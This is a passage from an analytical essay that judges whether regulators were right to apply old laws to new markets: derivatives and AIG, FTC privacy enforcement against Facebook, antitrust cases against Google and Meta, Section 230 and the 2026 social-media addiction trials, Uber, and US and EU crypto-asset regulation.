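Regulators were wrong to judge that existing supervision and market discipline were enough. Serious harm followed about ten years later, and Congress replaced the arrangements. AIG's rating was well above the A that Greenspan mentioned, so it had passed the market's main test, and its customers asked for little collateral at the start because of this rating. When the rating fell, the same contracts drained AIG's cash. The Working Group's decision to leave insurers' affiliates to private discipline because they were small also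 proved a serious mistake.

The evidence is more mixed on whether the old Commodity Exchange Act was the wrong tool. Congress wrote new duties for swap dealers rather than simply applying the 1936 futures rules to swaps. But it put most of those duties into the same Act and chose the CFTC to enforce them. The agency has since used the Act against some sellers of crypto-assets.

In October 2008 Greenspan conceded to a House committee that he had been wrong to assume banks' self-interest would protect their shareholders, though he still thought derivatives other than credit default swaps were working well. Interest-rate swaps, which made up most of the market in 1998, did not cause AIG's collapse.

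Nobody knows whether the CFTC would have prevented that collapse if the others had let Born continue. It had only asked questions, and credit default swaps were still a tiny part of the market. Even with good reports, the agency would have had to notice that much of AIG's protection depended on the American housing market and then persuade a profitable, highly rated company to stop. It would have had to do both before early 2006, when AIG decided to stop selling protection on securities backed by risky mortgages but kept most of the contracts it had already sold.

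## Whether enforcement works in time: online platforms

Before the 2008 crisis, regulators did not know what AIG had promised to pay. Online platforms were easier to watch, and rivals and privacy groups often complained to regulators within months of a change they disliked. But enforcement was usually too slow, because a platform could gain hundreds of millions of users while an agency was still working on its first case.

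### Privacy promises and the FTC

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law in most American industries, asked Congress in May 2000 for a general law on online privacy. Its report *Privacy Online* (2000) described a survey of 335 busy commercial websites, 97 per cent of which collected email addresses or other identifying information. Most posted some statement about privacy, but only 20 per cent of the sites that collected such information even partly met four basic standards: telling visitors what the site collected, giving them a choice about further uses, letting them see and correct their data, and keeping it secure. The FTC could act against sites that broke their own privacy promises, but it generally could not require sites to make any.

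The commissioners split three to two. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* called the report "embarrassingly flawed" and objected to giving up on industry self-regulation so soon.

Timothy Muris became chairman in June 2001 and took a different position that October. He said in *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference* (Muris 2001) that the country needed "more law enforcement, not more laws", and he promised to increase the agency's privacy resources by 50 per cent. A recent financial privacy law had produced a great many notices that hardly anyone could understand, and he doubted that Congress could do better with a broader law. He also thought it odd to regulate only websites when companies collected more information offline, and he wanted better figures on costs. One industry estimate was that new privacy laws would cost up to $30 billion, according to Government Technology,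 though a privacy advocate replied that such studies left out the sales that stronger protection might bring.

Muris said that whether more laws would eventually be necessary required further study, so his judgment that existing law was adequate was provisional. That judgment also produced one clear success, the national "do not call" list, which he proposed in the same speech using the FTC's existing power to make rules for telemarketers. The list opened in 2003. When a federal judge ruled that September that the agency lacked the authority to run it, Congress supplied the authority within a week.

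### How settlements became privacy law

The FTC's main tool was a 1938 amendment that bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Neither definition mentions personal data.

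Solove and Hartzog's *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) explains how the agency built a body of privacy law on these words. In the late 1990s websites began posting privacy policies, partly to show that they could regulate themselves, and the FTC treated a broken promise in a policy as deception. In its first internet privacy case, in 1998, the FTC accused the web-hosting company GeoCities of misleading people about why it collected their information.

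Customers who sued under contract law over broken privacy policies nearly always lost. When JetBlue passengers complained that the airline had shared their data, they could not show a loss that a court would compensate. The FTC did not have to prove that any particular customer had lost money.

Nearly every company the FTC accused settled. Privacy lawyers then studied the settlements to predict what the agency would demand next, and the demands became more specific. The FTC began to object to weak data security and retroactive policy changes, even when the companies had not promised otherwise. Solove and Hartzog compare the result to common law, the rules that judges build up case by case. The International Center for Law & Economics argues in *FTC Process and the Misguided Notion of an FTC "Common Law"* that the FTC's process is too different from a lawsuit for the comparison to work. Few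 judges tested the agency's theories, so its settlements may have required more than a court would have.

The FTC also worked on a small scale. It brought just over 170 privacy complaints between 1997 and early 2014, and its privacy division had about 45 staff.

### Facebook's two settlements

In November 2011 Facebook settled an eight-count complaint from the FTC. The agency alleged that the company had made some users' private information public in December 2009 without warning them. It also alleged that Facebook had let outside apps read nearly all of a user's data, despite saying the apps would see only what they needed, and had shared data with advertisers after promising not to.

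The settlement carried no fine, because the FTC could not normally impose one for a first violation of the ban. Facebook agreed to stop misleading users and to undergo an outside audit every two years for 20 years. If it broke the order, it could owe up to $16,000 per violation.

The order became final in August 2012. Seven years later, the FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook was breaking it within four months. The company had removed a notice from its main privacy page telling users that their friends' apps could see their information, but the sharing continued. In April 2014 Facebook said it would end this access, but the FTC alleged that some apps kept it until at least June 2018. The agency also took action against Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm that had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users through an app.

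Facebook paid $5 billion in July 2019, almost 20 times the previous record for a privacy penalty anywhere. That was also about a month's revenue for the company, which had taken in $55.8 billion in 2018. The new order barred auditors from relying mainly on what Facebook's managers told them, which suggests that the first auditors had trusted management too much. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. Consumer Reports (2019) welcomed the penalty but said it would not make a real difference unless Congress gave the FTC more authority and resources.

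Using an old statute, the FTC eventually obtained a very large penalty against Facebook and new duties for its board. But the penalty came more than six years after the alleged violations began, and the FTC could demand it only because it already had an order against the company.

### The loss of refunds

The FTC had found another way to get money for first offences. A provision from the 1970s let it ask a federal court for an injunction, and for decades appeals courts accepted that a judge who could grant one could also make a company repay its customers. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, decided on April 22, 2021, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this reading because the provision mentions only injunctions. As a result, Scott Tucker, who ran a payday loan business, no longer had to pay a $1.27 billion award (Morrison Foerster, 2021).

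The FTC can still recover money for a first offence, but it takes two cases instead of one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the agency must first win a cease-and-desist order in its own administrative process, then sue in federal court and prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. That is hard to prove when a company uses data in a new way that nobody has ruled on.

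*AMG* would not have prevented the Facebook penalty, because the FTC kept its power to penalise companies that break its orders. It also kept its remedies under some specific statutes, including the children's privacy statute. But when Muris said in 2001 that the FTC could do a great deal under existing laws, those laws still seemed to give it a power that the Supreme Court later took away.

### Scoring the privacy judgment

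By October 2011, ten years after the speech, Congress had passed no general privacy law and the FTC's approach had survived with little challenge in court, so Muris's judgment would have passed the ten-year test. The FTC announced its first settlement with Facebook in November 2011.

By 2021 the judgment that old rules covered online platforms had failed. Facebook's alleged violations had gone on for years, the *AMG* decision had weakened the FTC, and California had written its own general privacy law. By June 2026 there were 22 state privacy laws, and a House subcommittee was debating a bill to replace them with a national standard (IANS, 2026, *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection*). Democrats and privacy groups opposed the bill because they considered it weaker than some of the state laws it would override.

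Defenders of the FTC's approach can point out that the alternative also had economic costs. The economists Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the EU's general privacy regulation drove about a third of the apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. Some of those apps may have had little value, but the estimate supports Muris's worry about costs. The harm from Facebook's data sharing is also hard to value, since few users lost money.

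### Competition cases that outlast the market

In April 2007 the Antitrust Modernization Commission, a panel Congress had set up, concluded that industries built on innovation did not need different antitrust rules. The main American statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids companies from gaining or keeping a monopoly by improperly excluding rivals. European law similarly forbids dominant companies from abusing their position. Nobody seriously doubted that these laws applied to online platforms.

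| Case | Opened | Decision on liability | Remedy and appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Google Shopping | November 2010 | June 2017, against Google | €2.42 billion fine; final appeal rejected September 2024 |
| US, Google search | October 2020 | August 2024, against Google | Remedies September 2025; both sides appealed in early 2026 |
| US, Google advertising technology | January 2023 | April 2025, mostly against Google | Closing arguments on remedies November 2025 |
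| US, Meta | December 2020 | November 2025, for Meta | FTC appealed January 2026 |

The European Commission found that Google had put its own price-comparison service at the top of its search results and pushed rival services down, on average to the fourth page. The Commission spent about two years trying to negotiate a settlement before giving up. By the time it ordered Google to stop, the conduct had lasted more than nine years in some countries.

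Google had to change its search results in 2017 without waiting for its seven years of appeals to end, but the appeals left companies seeking compensation uncertain for longer. In November 2025 a Berlin court ordered Google to pay about €465 million to Idealo, a German price-comparison site.

The American search case was faster once it began, but it began late. The FTC investigated Google's search business and closed the inquiry in January 2013 without suing. The Justice Department sued in 2020 over Google's payments to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. Those payments came to $26.3 billion in 2021. Google already handled about 80 per cent of American searches in 2009, and by 2020 it handled nearly 90 per cent. Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly.

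At the remedy stage, Mehta banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he let it keep paying for default placement. One reason was that AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines while the case was under way.

A change in the market mattered even more in the Meta case. The FTC accused the company, formerly called Facebook, of buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 to eliminate competitors. The FTC had reviewed both deals at the time and let them go ahead. Judge James Boasberg held that the agency had to prove that Meta was currently a monopolist, whatever it had been earlier. By 2025 people spent only 17 per cent of their time on Facebook looking at posts from friends, and much of the rest watching the kind of video that TikTok and YouTube also offer. He counted those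 companies as competitors and found that Meta did not have a monopoly.

Defenders of existing law can reasonably say that the Meta case came out well. If TikTok could take so many users from Meta, the market may have corrected itself, and a quick order to break up the company might have been a mistake. But the ruling also supports the opposite view, because Boasberg did not have to decide whether Meta had a monopoly when it made its acquisitions. A company that illegally bought its main competitors could therefore escape liability if the case took long enough for new ones to appear.

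### Writing the duties in advance

The EU's legislators chose not to rely on such cases for the largest platforms. In the preamble to the Digital Markets Act (2022), they accepted that competition law applied to these companies but said it worked only after the fact and needed a long investigation of complex facts each time. Under the Act, the European Commission instead names a company as a "gatekeeper" in advance, mainly because of its size, and a fixed list of duties then applies. One duty forbids a gatekeeper from ranking its own services above similar ones, as Google had done with shopping. To enforce these duties, the Commission does not have to define a market or prove that a practice harms competition.

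Britain's Competition and Markets Authority similarly concluded in 2020, after a year-long study of digital advertising, that its existing powers were not enough. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 gives the authority nine months to decide whether a company has "strategic market status" in a digital activity. It can then write rules for a company that does. This is slower than a fixed list, but the rules can suit each business.

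The early European cases have been faster than Google Shopping. The Act's main duties took effect in March 2024, and the Commission opened its first investigations that month. It fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million about 13 months later, in April 2025, whereas its Google Shopping decision had taken six years and seven months. Apple changed its App Store terms in June 2025. However, in another case opened in March 2024, on whether Google still favoured its own services in search, the Commission had issued only preliminary findings after a year, although the Act sets a target of twelve months for a decision.

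Enforcement should also leave users better off, and there is less evidence of that. Some small browser companies reported a jump in iPhone installations after Apple began showing European users a list of browsers to choose from. But Meta launched its Threads app in the EU five months after launching it elsewhere, and Apple held back some AI features there, both citing the regulatory environment. These delays were real, although the companies had a reason to blame the law for them.

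Britain's Act has had less time to work. The authority opened its investigation of Google search in January 2025 and gave Google strategic market status that October, which did not in itself require the company to change anything. It proposed the first rules in January 2026, a year after opening the investigation.

European and British authorities judged that general competition law was enough. Those judgments failed on enforcement capacity, since legislators added a new regime for the same companies and much of the same conduct. The American judgment of 2007 held on reach and fit, because courts applied the Sherman Act to Google without changing the statute. It failed on enforcement capacity in search, if a monopoly that Google illegally maintained for years counts as serious harm. The score for the Meta case is not settled while the appeal continues.

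### Section 230 and the liability it removed

Congress made nearly the opposite judgment about harm to users. In 1996 it decided that existing law fitted the internet badly and removed part of that law.

Under the older law, a newspaper could be liable for a defamatory letter it printed, while a bookshop was generally liable only if it knew or had reason to know what was in a book. In 1991 a federal judge in New York treated the online service CompuServe like a bookshop because it did not review what people posted. Four years later, a state judge treated its competitor Prodigy as a publisher because it removed some offensive posts. A company could therefore reduce its risk by not moderating.

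Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act ended this problem by providing that an online service must not be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of what someone else posts. Courts soon read it broadly. In 1995 an anonymous America Online user advertised T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the ad. Zeran received a stream of threatening calls and complained to the company repeatedly. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that he could not sue the company, even though it knew about the posts. The ruling freed online services from a bookshop's liability as well as a publisher's.

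Supporters of Section 230 argue that websites could never have carried so many people's posts if each one might lead to a lawsuit. Critics say it also protected companies that ignored serious harm, and the two sides can both be right. If old law failed to control social media, as some people complain, that is partly because this newer statute shielded websites from it.

### The 2026 trials

Lawyers eventually found that they might avoid Section 230 by suing over how a company designed its product instead of what users posted. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap over a feature that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a high-speed car crash.

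Thousands of plaintiffs then made similar claims about features such as endless scrolling and automatic playback. In October 2023 Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles rejected their product liability claims but let them argue ordinary negligence. A month later a federal judge in California considered the features one by one and allowed some product liability claims. In December 2023 New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta under the state's general consumer protection and nuisance laws. His suit is the closest thing here to an official judgment that existing law was adequate.

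New Mexico won first, on March 24, 2026, when a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from child predators, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

The next day, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube had been negligent and had failed to warn of their platforms' dangers. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, had used social media compulsively as a small child and later suffered from depression and anxiety. Good Morning America (2026) reported that the jurors split ten to two on every question and assigned Meta 70 per cent of the responsibility. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports $3 million in compensatory damages, plus punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube.

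The trial judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict in June, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported. Meta and Google had both appealed by mid-July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

Six million dollars is trivial for companies of this size, but the verdict could influence thousands of similar lawsuits (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*). People suing the makers of AI chatbots have borrowed the same legal theory. An appeals court could still decide that endless scrolling is inseparable from the posts it displays, in which case Section 230 might block the claims. Causation is also hard to prove. Meta says that teenagers' mental health is too complex to link to a single app, and a jury's finding about one woman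 does not establish how social media affects teenagers in general.

The verdicts are the best evidence so far that negligence and consumer law can govern platform design. But they came more than fifteen years after Instagram launched, so even if they survive, the law will have worked too late for many of the app's first child users. Torrez's judgment cannot get a final score before December 2033.

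Congress may replace it sooner. The House passed a bill on children's online safety and privacy in June 2026, but Law360's *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate* reports that key senators thought it did too little to hold large companies accountable. In September a House subcommittee set aside a proposed social media ban for children and instead advanced a bill on parental consent, according to Roll Call's *Panel punts kids' social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026).

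### Ride-hailing and transport law

Meta and Google mostly accepted that competition and consumer law applied to them and disputed whether they had broken it. But ride-hailing companies deliberately operated outside taxi rules and argued that their apps were a new kind of service needing different legal treatment (Nelson 2025, *Disrupting the Disruption Narrative*). In Utah, Uber and Lyft drivers received tickets and substantial fines until the companies met state requirements such as background checks and insurance.

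In Europe, the argument was over whether Uber was an "information society service", such as a website that sells plane tickets, or a transport service. EU law makes it hard for a country to restrict information society services, but leaves local transport largely to national governments. A taxi drivers' association in Barcelona sued Uber for competing unfairly by using drivers without licences. Uber said it only connected drivers with passengers.

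The EU's Court of Justice rejected this in December 2017. It reasoned that Uber's unlicensed drivers would not have been in the market without the app, and that Uber controlled important conditions of the ride, including the maximum fare. It therefore classed the service as transport, which meant Spain could require licences.

The judgment that transport law applied to Uber has held in Europe, and authorities could begin fines and licence checks at once without waiting for a new statute. A Spanish judge ordered Uber to stop the service in December 2014, three years before the final ruling. Many American states instead wrote new laws for ride-hailing companies, which usually required insurance and background checks but did not impose the limits on numbers and fares that applied to taxis.

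## How several agencies applied old laws to crypto-assets

Crypto-assets could fall into several more legal categories than the two that the Spanish taxi drivers and Uber argued over, because people use crypto-assets both to pay for things and to speculate. Between 2013 and 2022, five federal agencies and offices each judged that a law they already enforced covered some part of the crypto business.

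A crypto-asset, or token, is a digital unit of value. A network of computers records its owner in a shared ledger called a blockchain. An exchange is a business where people trade tokens for dollars or other tokens, and it often holds its customers' tokens for them. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that moves tokens when someone meets its conditions. Its developers can write it so that nobody, including them, can later change or stop it.

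| Agency and year | Old legal term | Whom it mainly affected |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), 2013 | Money transmitter | Exchanges |
| Internal Revenue Service (IRS), 2014 | Property | Anyone who sells or spends a token |
| CFTC, 2015 | Commodity | Derivatives platforms and fraudsters |
| SEC, 2017 | Investment contract | Companies that sell new tokens |
| Treasury's sanctions office, 2022 | Property of a foreign person | Users of one smart-contract service |

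### Money transmitters, property and commodities

FinCEN is the Treasury bureau that enforces the main American law against money laundering. Its rules require money transmitters such as Western Union to register, keep records and report suspicious transactions. In guidance on virtual currencies, FinCEN (2013) pointed out that its definition of money transmission included moving "other value that substitutes for currency". An exchange that handled bitcoin was therefore a money transmitter, but a person who spent bitcoin in a shop was not.

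The guidance went too far in treating anyone who created bitcoin and sold it for dollars as a money transmitter. This would have included hobbyists who earned coins by running the network's software at home. In January 2014, FinCEN ruled that people who created bitcoin for themselves did not have to register.

FinCEN's main reading of the law held up. A federal judge in New York agreed in 2014 that bitcoin counted as "money" or "funds" under the related criminal ban on unlicensed transmitters, and in 2021 Congress amended the statute to include FinCEN's phrase about substitutes for currency. Enforcement was slower. Binance, which became the world's largest exchange soon after it opened in 2017, did not admit to breaking these rules until November 2023, when it agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion.

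The IRS (2014) decided that virtual currency was property for tax purposes, so the general rules for property applied. Someone who buys a token for $2 and later spends it on a $5 coffee therefore has a taxable gain of $3. The rules work acceptably for investors but badly for people who want to use tokens as money.

The IRS also had trouble identifying who owed tax. In each year from 2013 to 2015, only 800 to 900 people reported a gain or loss that appeared to come from bitcoin, although the American exchange Coinbase had millions of customers. The IRS went to court and in 2017 won access to Coinbase's records on about 14,000 customers. In 2021 Congress required exchanges to report customers' sales to the IRS, as stockbrokers do, and reporting began with sales made in 2025.

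The judgment that tokens were property therefore held, with amendment. The notice's statement that no country treated virtual currency as legal tender also went out of date when El Salvador adopted bitcoin in 2021. The IRS's *N-23-34, updates Notice 2014-21, digital currencies* (2023) corrected the statement without changing the tax treatment.

In 2015 the CFTC, which had lost the argument over swaps in 1998, took action against Coinflip, a small San Francisco company that ran an online market in bitcoin options. In its order, the CFTC (2015) found for the first time that bitcoin and other virtual currencies were commodities, so options on them had to follow the rules for other commodity options.

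Coinflip settled, so the first court test came in *CFTC v. McDonnell* (2018). Patrick McDonnell had sold memberships in trading groups that promised profits of up to 300 per cent a week, then deleted his websites and kept the money. Judge Jack Weinstein held that virtual currencies fitted the statute's definition of a commodity, which lists products such as grains, eggs and frozen orange juice and then adds "all other goods and articles" in which people trade futures. He also held that the CFTC could pursue fraud in commodity sales even when no futures were involved.

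Judge Weinstein relied partly on deference to the agency, which a judge could not do today, but the statute's broad wording supports his ruling without that deference. The CFTC's reading lasted ten years with one notable amendment, a 2025 exclusion for certain tokens pegged to the dollar.

### Applying the *Howey* test

The SEC made the most ambitious claim. The Securities Act of 1933 requires a company that sells securities to register the sale and give buyers detailed information, unless an exemption applies. The Act's list of securities includes stocks, bonds and "investment contracts", a term it does not define.

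The Supreme Court defined the term in *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946). Howey sold strips of a Florida citrus grove, mostly to people who lived elsewhere, and offered to tend the trees and sell the fruit for them. The Court held that the arrangement was an investment contract. Lawyers usually divide its test into four parts:

1. People invest money
2. in a common enterprise
3. with a reasonable expectation of profit
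4. that comes from the efforts of others.

The SEC and CFTC's *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026) combines the last two elements of the test and so lists three, but the content is the same. Courts have applied the test to schemes involving beavers, chinchillas and Scotch whisky.

Suppose a start-up sells ten million tokens at $1 each and promises to use the money to build a file-storage network, where customers will pay with the tokens. The sale passes all four parts of the test because buyers have invested money, the start-up has pooled it in one project on which they all depend, they expect the tokens to gain value once the network opens, and they rely on the start-up to build it.

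A year later, one of these buyers sells 500 tokens to a stranger on an exchange for $2 each. Like the original buyers, the stranger has paid money and may hope that the start-up's work will raise the price. But the start-up receives none of this money and has no contract with the stranger, who may never have read its promises. It is much harder to say whether this second sale is an investment contract. The answer matters greatly to the exchange, because it has to register with the SEC only if it handles securities.

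### From the DAO to "the vast majority" of tokens

In 2016 an organisation called The DAO sold tokens for cryptocurrency worth about $150 million. It planned to invest the money in projects that token holders would choose by vote. An attacker used a flaw in its smart contract to take about a third of the funds. The SEC reported in July 2017 that the tokens were securities, because holders depended on the founders and on the people who selected projects for the vote. It brought no charges but warned others that securities law applied to them.

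Courts generally agreed with the SEC that securities law applied to companies that sold new tokens to raise money. In 2020, for example, a federal judge stopped the messaging company Telegram from delivering tokens for which investors had paid $1.7 billion.

Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC from April 2021 to January 2025, extended the claim to most of the crypto market. He argued from August 2021 that trading and lending platforms often dealt in securities. In September 2022 he said that "the vast majority" of nearly 10,000 tokens were securities and that existing law protected their buyers. In June 2023 the SEC sued Binance and Coinbase for operating without registration.

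Gensler had weakened his own position in May 2021, shortly after taking office, when he told a House committee that crypto exchanges had no regulatory framework at either the SEC or the CFTC and suggested that Congress provide one. Coinbase and others quoted this testimony against him, much as broadcasters had quoted the FCC's request for power over give-away shows.

### Two judges and one courthouse

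In July 2023 two federal judges in Manhattan disagreed about how the law treats tokens that a company sells through an exchange. The first case was against Ripple, which had sold about $1.5 billion of a token called XRP. Judge Analisa Torres held that Ripple's direct sales to hedge funds and other institutions were investment contracts. But about half of the money came from sales on exchanges, where buyers could not tell whether they were paying Ripple or someone else. Torres held that these buyers could not reasonably have expected Ripple to use their money to earn them a profit.

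Judge Jed Rakoff rejected this reasoning 18 days later in a case against Terraform, whose tokens had collapsed in May 2022, losing about $40 billion in value. He noted that Terraform had advertised its plans to everyone and that nothing in *Howey* makes the result depend on whether a person bought directly from the issuer. Torres's approach oddly gives hedge funds the protection of securities law but denies it to members of the public, who need it more.

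Neither judge ruled on resales between strangers. In 2024 a third judge let the SEC proceed against Coinbase over such sales, while a fourth, in the Binance case, dismissed a claim about resales of Binance's own token. In January 2025 the Coinbase judge allowed the company to seek an early appeal, which might have settled the question, but the SEC dropped the case the next month.

### Coinbase's request for rules

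In July 2022 Coinbase petitioned the SEC to write rules explaining which tokens were securities and how a crypto business could comply. It argued that the existing duties did not work for crypto even if they applied. An SEC-registered stock exchange, for instance, deals with brokers, while a crypto exchange deals directly with the public and keeps its customers' tokens. The standard disclosure forms cover a company's managers and profits, but a token buyer also needs to know who can change the token's code and how many more tokens the code will create.

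The SEC refused in December 2023. It said in a short letter that it had other priorities and disagreed that existing law was unworkable. In January 2025 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, called this explanation conclusory and ordered the SEC to give a better one, but did not make it write rules. Judge Stephanos Bibas added in a separate opinion that the old rules fitted the technology poorly, and that suing companies without telling them how to comply raised constitutional concerns about fair notice.

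The SEC had made some effort to adapt. In December 2020 it set conditions under which a broker could hold crypto securities for customers, if it handled no other tokens. No firm qualified until May 2023. An ordinary crypto exchange could not have met these conditions, because its customers also wanted bitcoin, which the SEC agreed was not a security.

### The reversal

President Trump took office on January 20, 2025, and the SEC's acting chairman set up a crypto task force the next day. By the end of May the agency had dropped its cases against Coinbase, Binance and another large exchange, Kraken. Ripple and the SEC abandoned their appeals in August, which left Torres's ruling and a $125 million penalty in place.

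Paul Atkins, the SEC's new chairman, described the earlier policy as fitting a "square peg in a round hole", according to Reed Smith's *SEC Proposes New Crypto Offering Framework, Marking Shift from "Regulation by Enforcement"*. In March 2026, the SEC and CFTC published an interpretation that names 16 well-known tokens, including XRP, as "digital commodities" that are not themselves securities. The list also includes Solana and Cardano, which the SEC had called securities when it sued Coinbase.

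However, under the interpretation, a company that sells a token while promising work that will make it valuable is still selling an investment contract. Resales remain covered for as long as buyers would reasonably connect those promises with the token. The connection ends when the company does what it promised or announces widely that it has given up. In the storage example, the stranger's purchase would probably be a securities transaction if the start-up were still building the network, but not after it had finished.

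Unlike Torres, the agencies focus on what the buyer has reason to expect from the company and put less weight on who received the money. Judges can still disagree, because the SEC must follow the *Howey* test and cannot bind courts to its own interpretation.

### Sanctions on a program that nobody owns

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that mixes many people's tokens so that outsiders cannot easily trace a payment. Some people use it for privacy. North Korean hackers also used it, and in August 2022 the Treasury's sanctions office said they had laundered more than $455 million through it. The office banned Americans from using Tornado Cash, relying on a 1977 statute that lets the president block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest.

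Six users sued, and Coinbase paid for the case. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (November 2024), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the unchangeable smart contracts were not property, because nobody could own them. In 2020 more than a thousand people had taken part in a procedure that permanently ended the developers' control. After that, no one could sell the code or keep anyone else from using it. The judges also rejected the Treasury's argument that the programs were contracts or services, and noted that North Korea had kept using the smart contracts despite the sanctions. They said Congress was responsible for updating the statute.

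The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, so its judgment about the reach of the old law failed. It could still sanction the hackers, and prosecutors could charge people who had built or run the service. In August 2025 a jury convicted one developer, Roman Storm, of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on whether he had conspired to violate sanctions. Storm asked the judge to set the conviction aside.

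### New statutes, in part

Congress has replaced the old law for only one kind of token, the payment stablecoin, which is used for payments and meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The GENIUS Act of July 2025 requires issuers to get a licence and to hold a dollar in cash, short-term government debt or similar assets for every dollar of tokens. Under the Act, these stablecoins are neither securities nor commodities. Its main provisions take effect by January 2027.

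A broader bill, the CLARITY Act, would divide the rest of the market between the SEC and the CFTC. A token could move from the SEC's control to the CFTC's once its blockchain passed a maturity test, and exchanges for digital commodities would have to register (summarised in Amendment's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*). The House passed the bill in July 2025, but it failed a procedural vote in the Senate on September 15, 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?* (2026).

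The SEC had already decided not to wait, and in August the SEC (2026) proposed a set of rules called Regulation Crypto Assets, which Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposes "Regulation Crypto Assets"* (2026) describes. Under the proposal, a start-up could raise up to $5 million over four years without full registration, and other companies could raise up to $75 million a year under stricter conditions. A company could also file a form certifying that it had finished or permanently stopped the work it had promised, after which its token would no longer be subject to an investment contract.

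These are still proposals. In November, Senator Elizabeth Warren and two colleagues asked the SEC to withdraw them, arguing that they would weaken investor protection (Ishtiaque, 2026, *US Senators Warn SEC's Crypto Proposal Could Weaken Securities Laws and Oversight*). Warren and one of the colleagues also objected to a separate exemption for platforms that trade shares and other securities in token form.

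The EU chose a new law much earlier. Its securities regulator advised in January 2019 that some tokens were financial instruments under existing law but that many fell outside it. In September 2020 the European Commission proposed the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, mainly to cover the tokens that existing law did not. The regulation requires most token issuers to publish a standard description of what they are selling, and requires exchanges to get a licence, which is valid in every member state.

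The regulation meant that European courts did not have to stretch an old definition to cover the whole market, but it took effect slowly. Its rules for exchanges did not apply until December 30, 2024, and some existing businesses had until July 2026 to get a licence. It also exempts services that run entirely without an intermediary, so it leaves open much the same problem that led the Treasury to lose in *Van Loon*.

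### What FTX's collapse proves

FTX, an exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried ran from the Bahamas, went bankrupt in November 2022 owing customers about $8 billion it did not have. It had secretly lent their money to Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

Gensler's supporters saw the collapse as proof that crypto exchanges should follow securities law, which generally keeps an exchange separate from the firms that trade on it and hold customers' assets. His critics replied that the SEC had claimed authority over such businesses for more than a year and had missed the largest fraud among them. They added that unclear American rules had encouraged exchanges to move abroad.

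FTX is weak evidence for either side. Its main exchange was outside the United States and officially closed to Americans, so the SEC might have had little power over it even under a perfect statute. Lending out customers' money without telling them was already a crime.

The FTX group offers a more useful comparison. LedgerX, an American derivatives exchange owned by FTX, was registered with the CFTC and had to keep customers' assets separate from its own. It stayed solvent. Japan had adopted similar rules for crypto exchanges after earlier thefts, and customers of FTX's Japanese subsidiary could withdraw their assets from February 2023, long before most other FTX customers recovered anything. These examples support imposing specific duties and having a regulator check compliance in advance. Either an old statute or a new one can create such duties.

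Celsius, a New Jersey company that took in customers' tokens and promised interest on them, is a better test of the SEC's judgment. In September 2021, New Jersey officials ordered it to stop offering these accounts to new customers because they were unregistered securities. The SEC took the same view of a competitor, BlockFi, which agreed in February 2022 to pay $100 million to the SEC and the states. Celsius froze withdrawals in June 2022 and went bankrupt in July, owing its customers about $4.7 billion. The SEC did not sue Celsius until July 2023.

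### Whether the SEC was wrong

The SEC was mostly right that securities law applied to companies that sold new tokens to the public. Courts agreed in cases from Telegram to Terraform, and the current SEC still holds this view. Courts have not settled whether the law also covered ordinary trading on exchanges, because trial judges split and no appeals court ruled.

The evidence that the duties were unworkable is stronger. No large crypto exchange registered under them, and the SEC now concedes, according to Dechert, that applying the existing requirements hindered investment and pushed some companies to sell tokens offshore. That statement is partly the new leadership's criticism of the old. But the poor fit was also partly the SEC's choice, since it has broad power to grant exemptions from the securities laws and could have proposed something like the 2026 rules years earlier. Gensler's defenders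 can answer that many crypto companies wanted no disclosure rules, even workable ones.

Politics explains why the SEC dropped its largest crypto cases when it did. The crypto industry had spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections, and the Trump family had its own crypto business. Neither the statute nor the binding precedent had changed, and the SEC dropped the cases before the courts could decide whether its reading of the law was right.

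The scoring rule has no exception for an agency that changes its mind. Gensler's judgment still failed, because customers of Celsius and other American platforms suffered serious losses while he was saying that existing law protected them. It failed on enforcement capacity, regardless of how the courts would have ruled on resales. The narrower judgment in the DAO report cannot get a final score until July 2027.

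### Why the narrower judgments lasted

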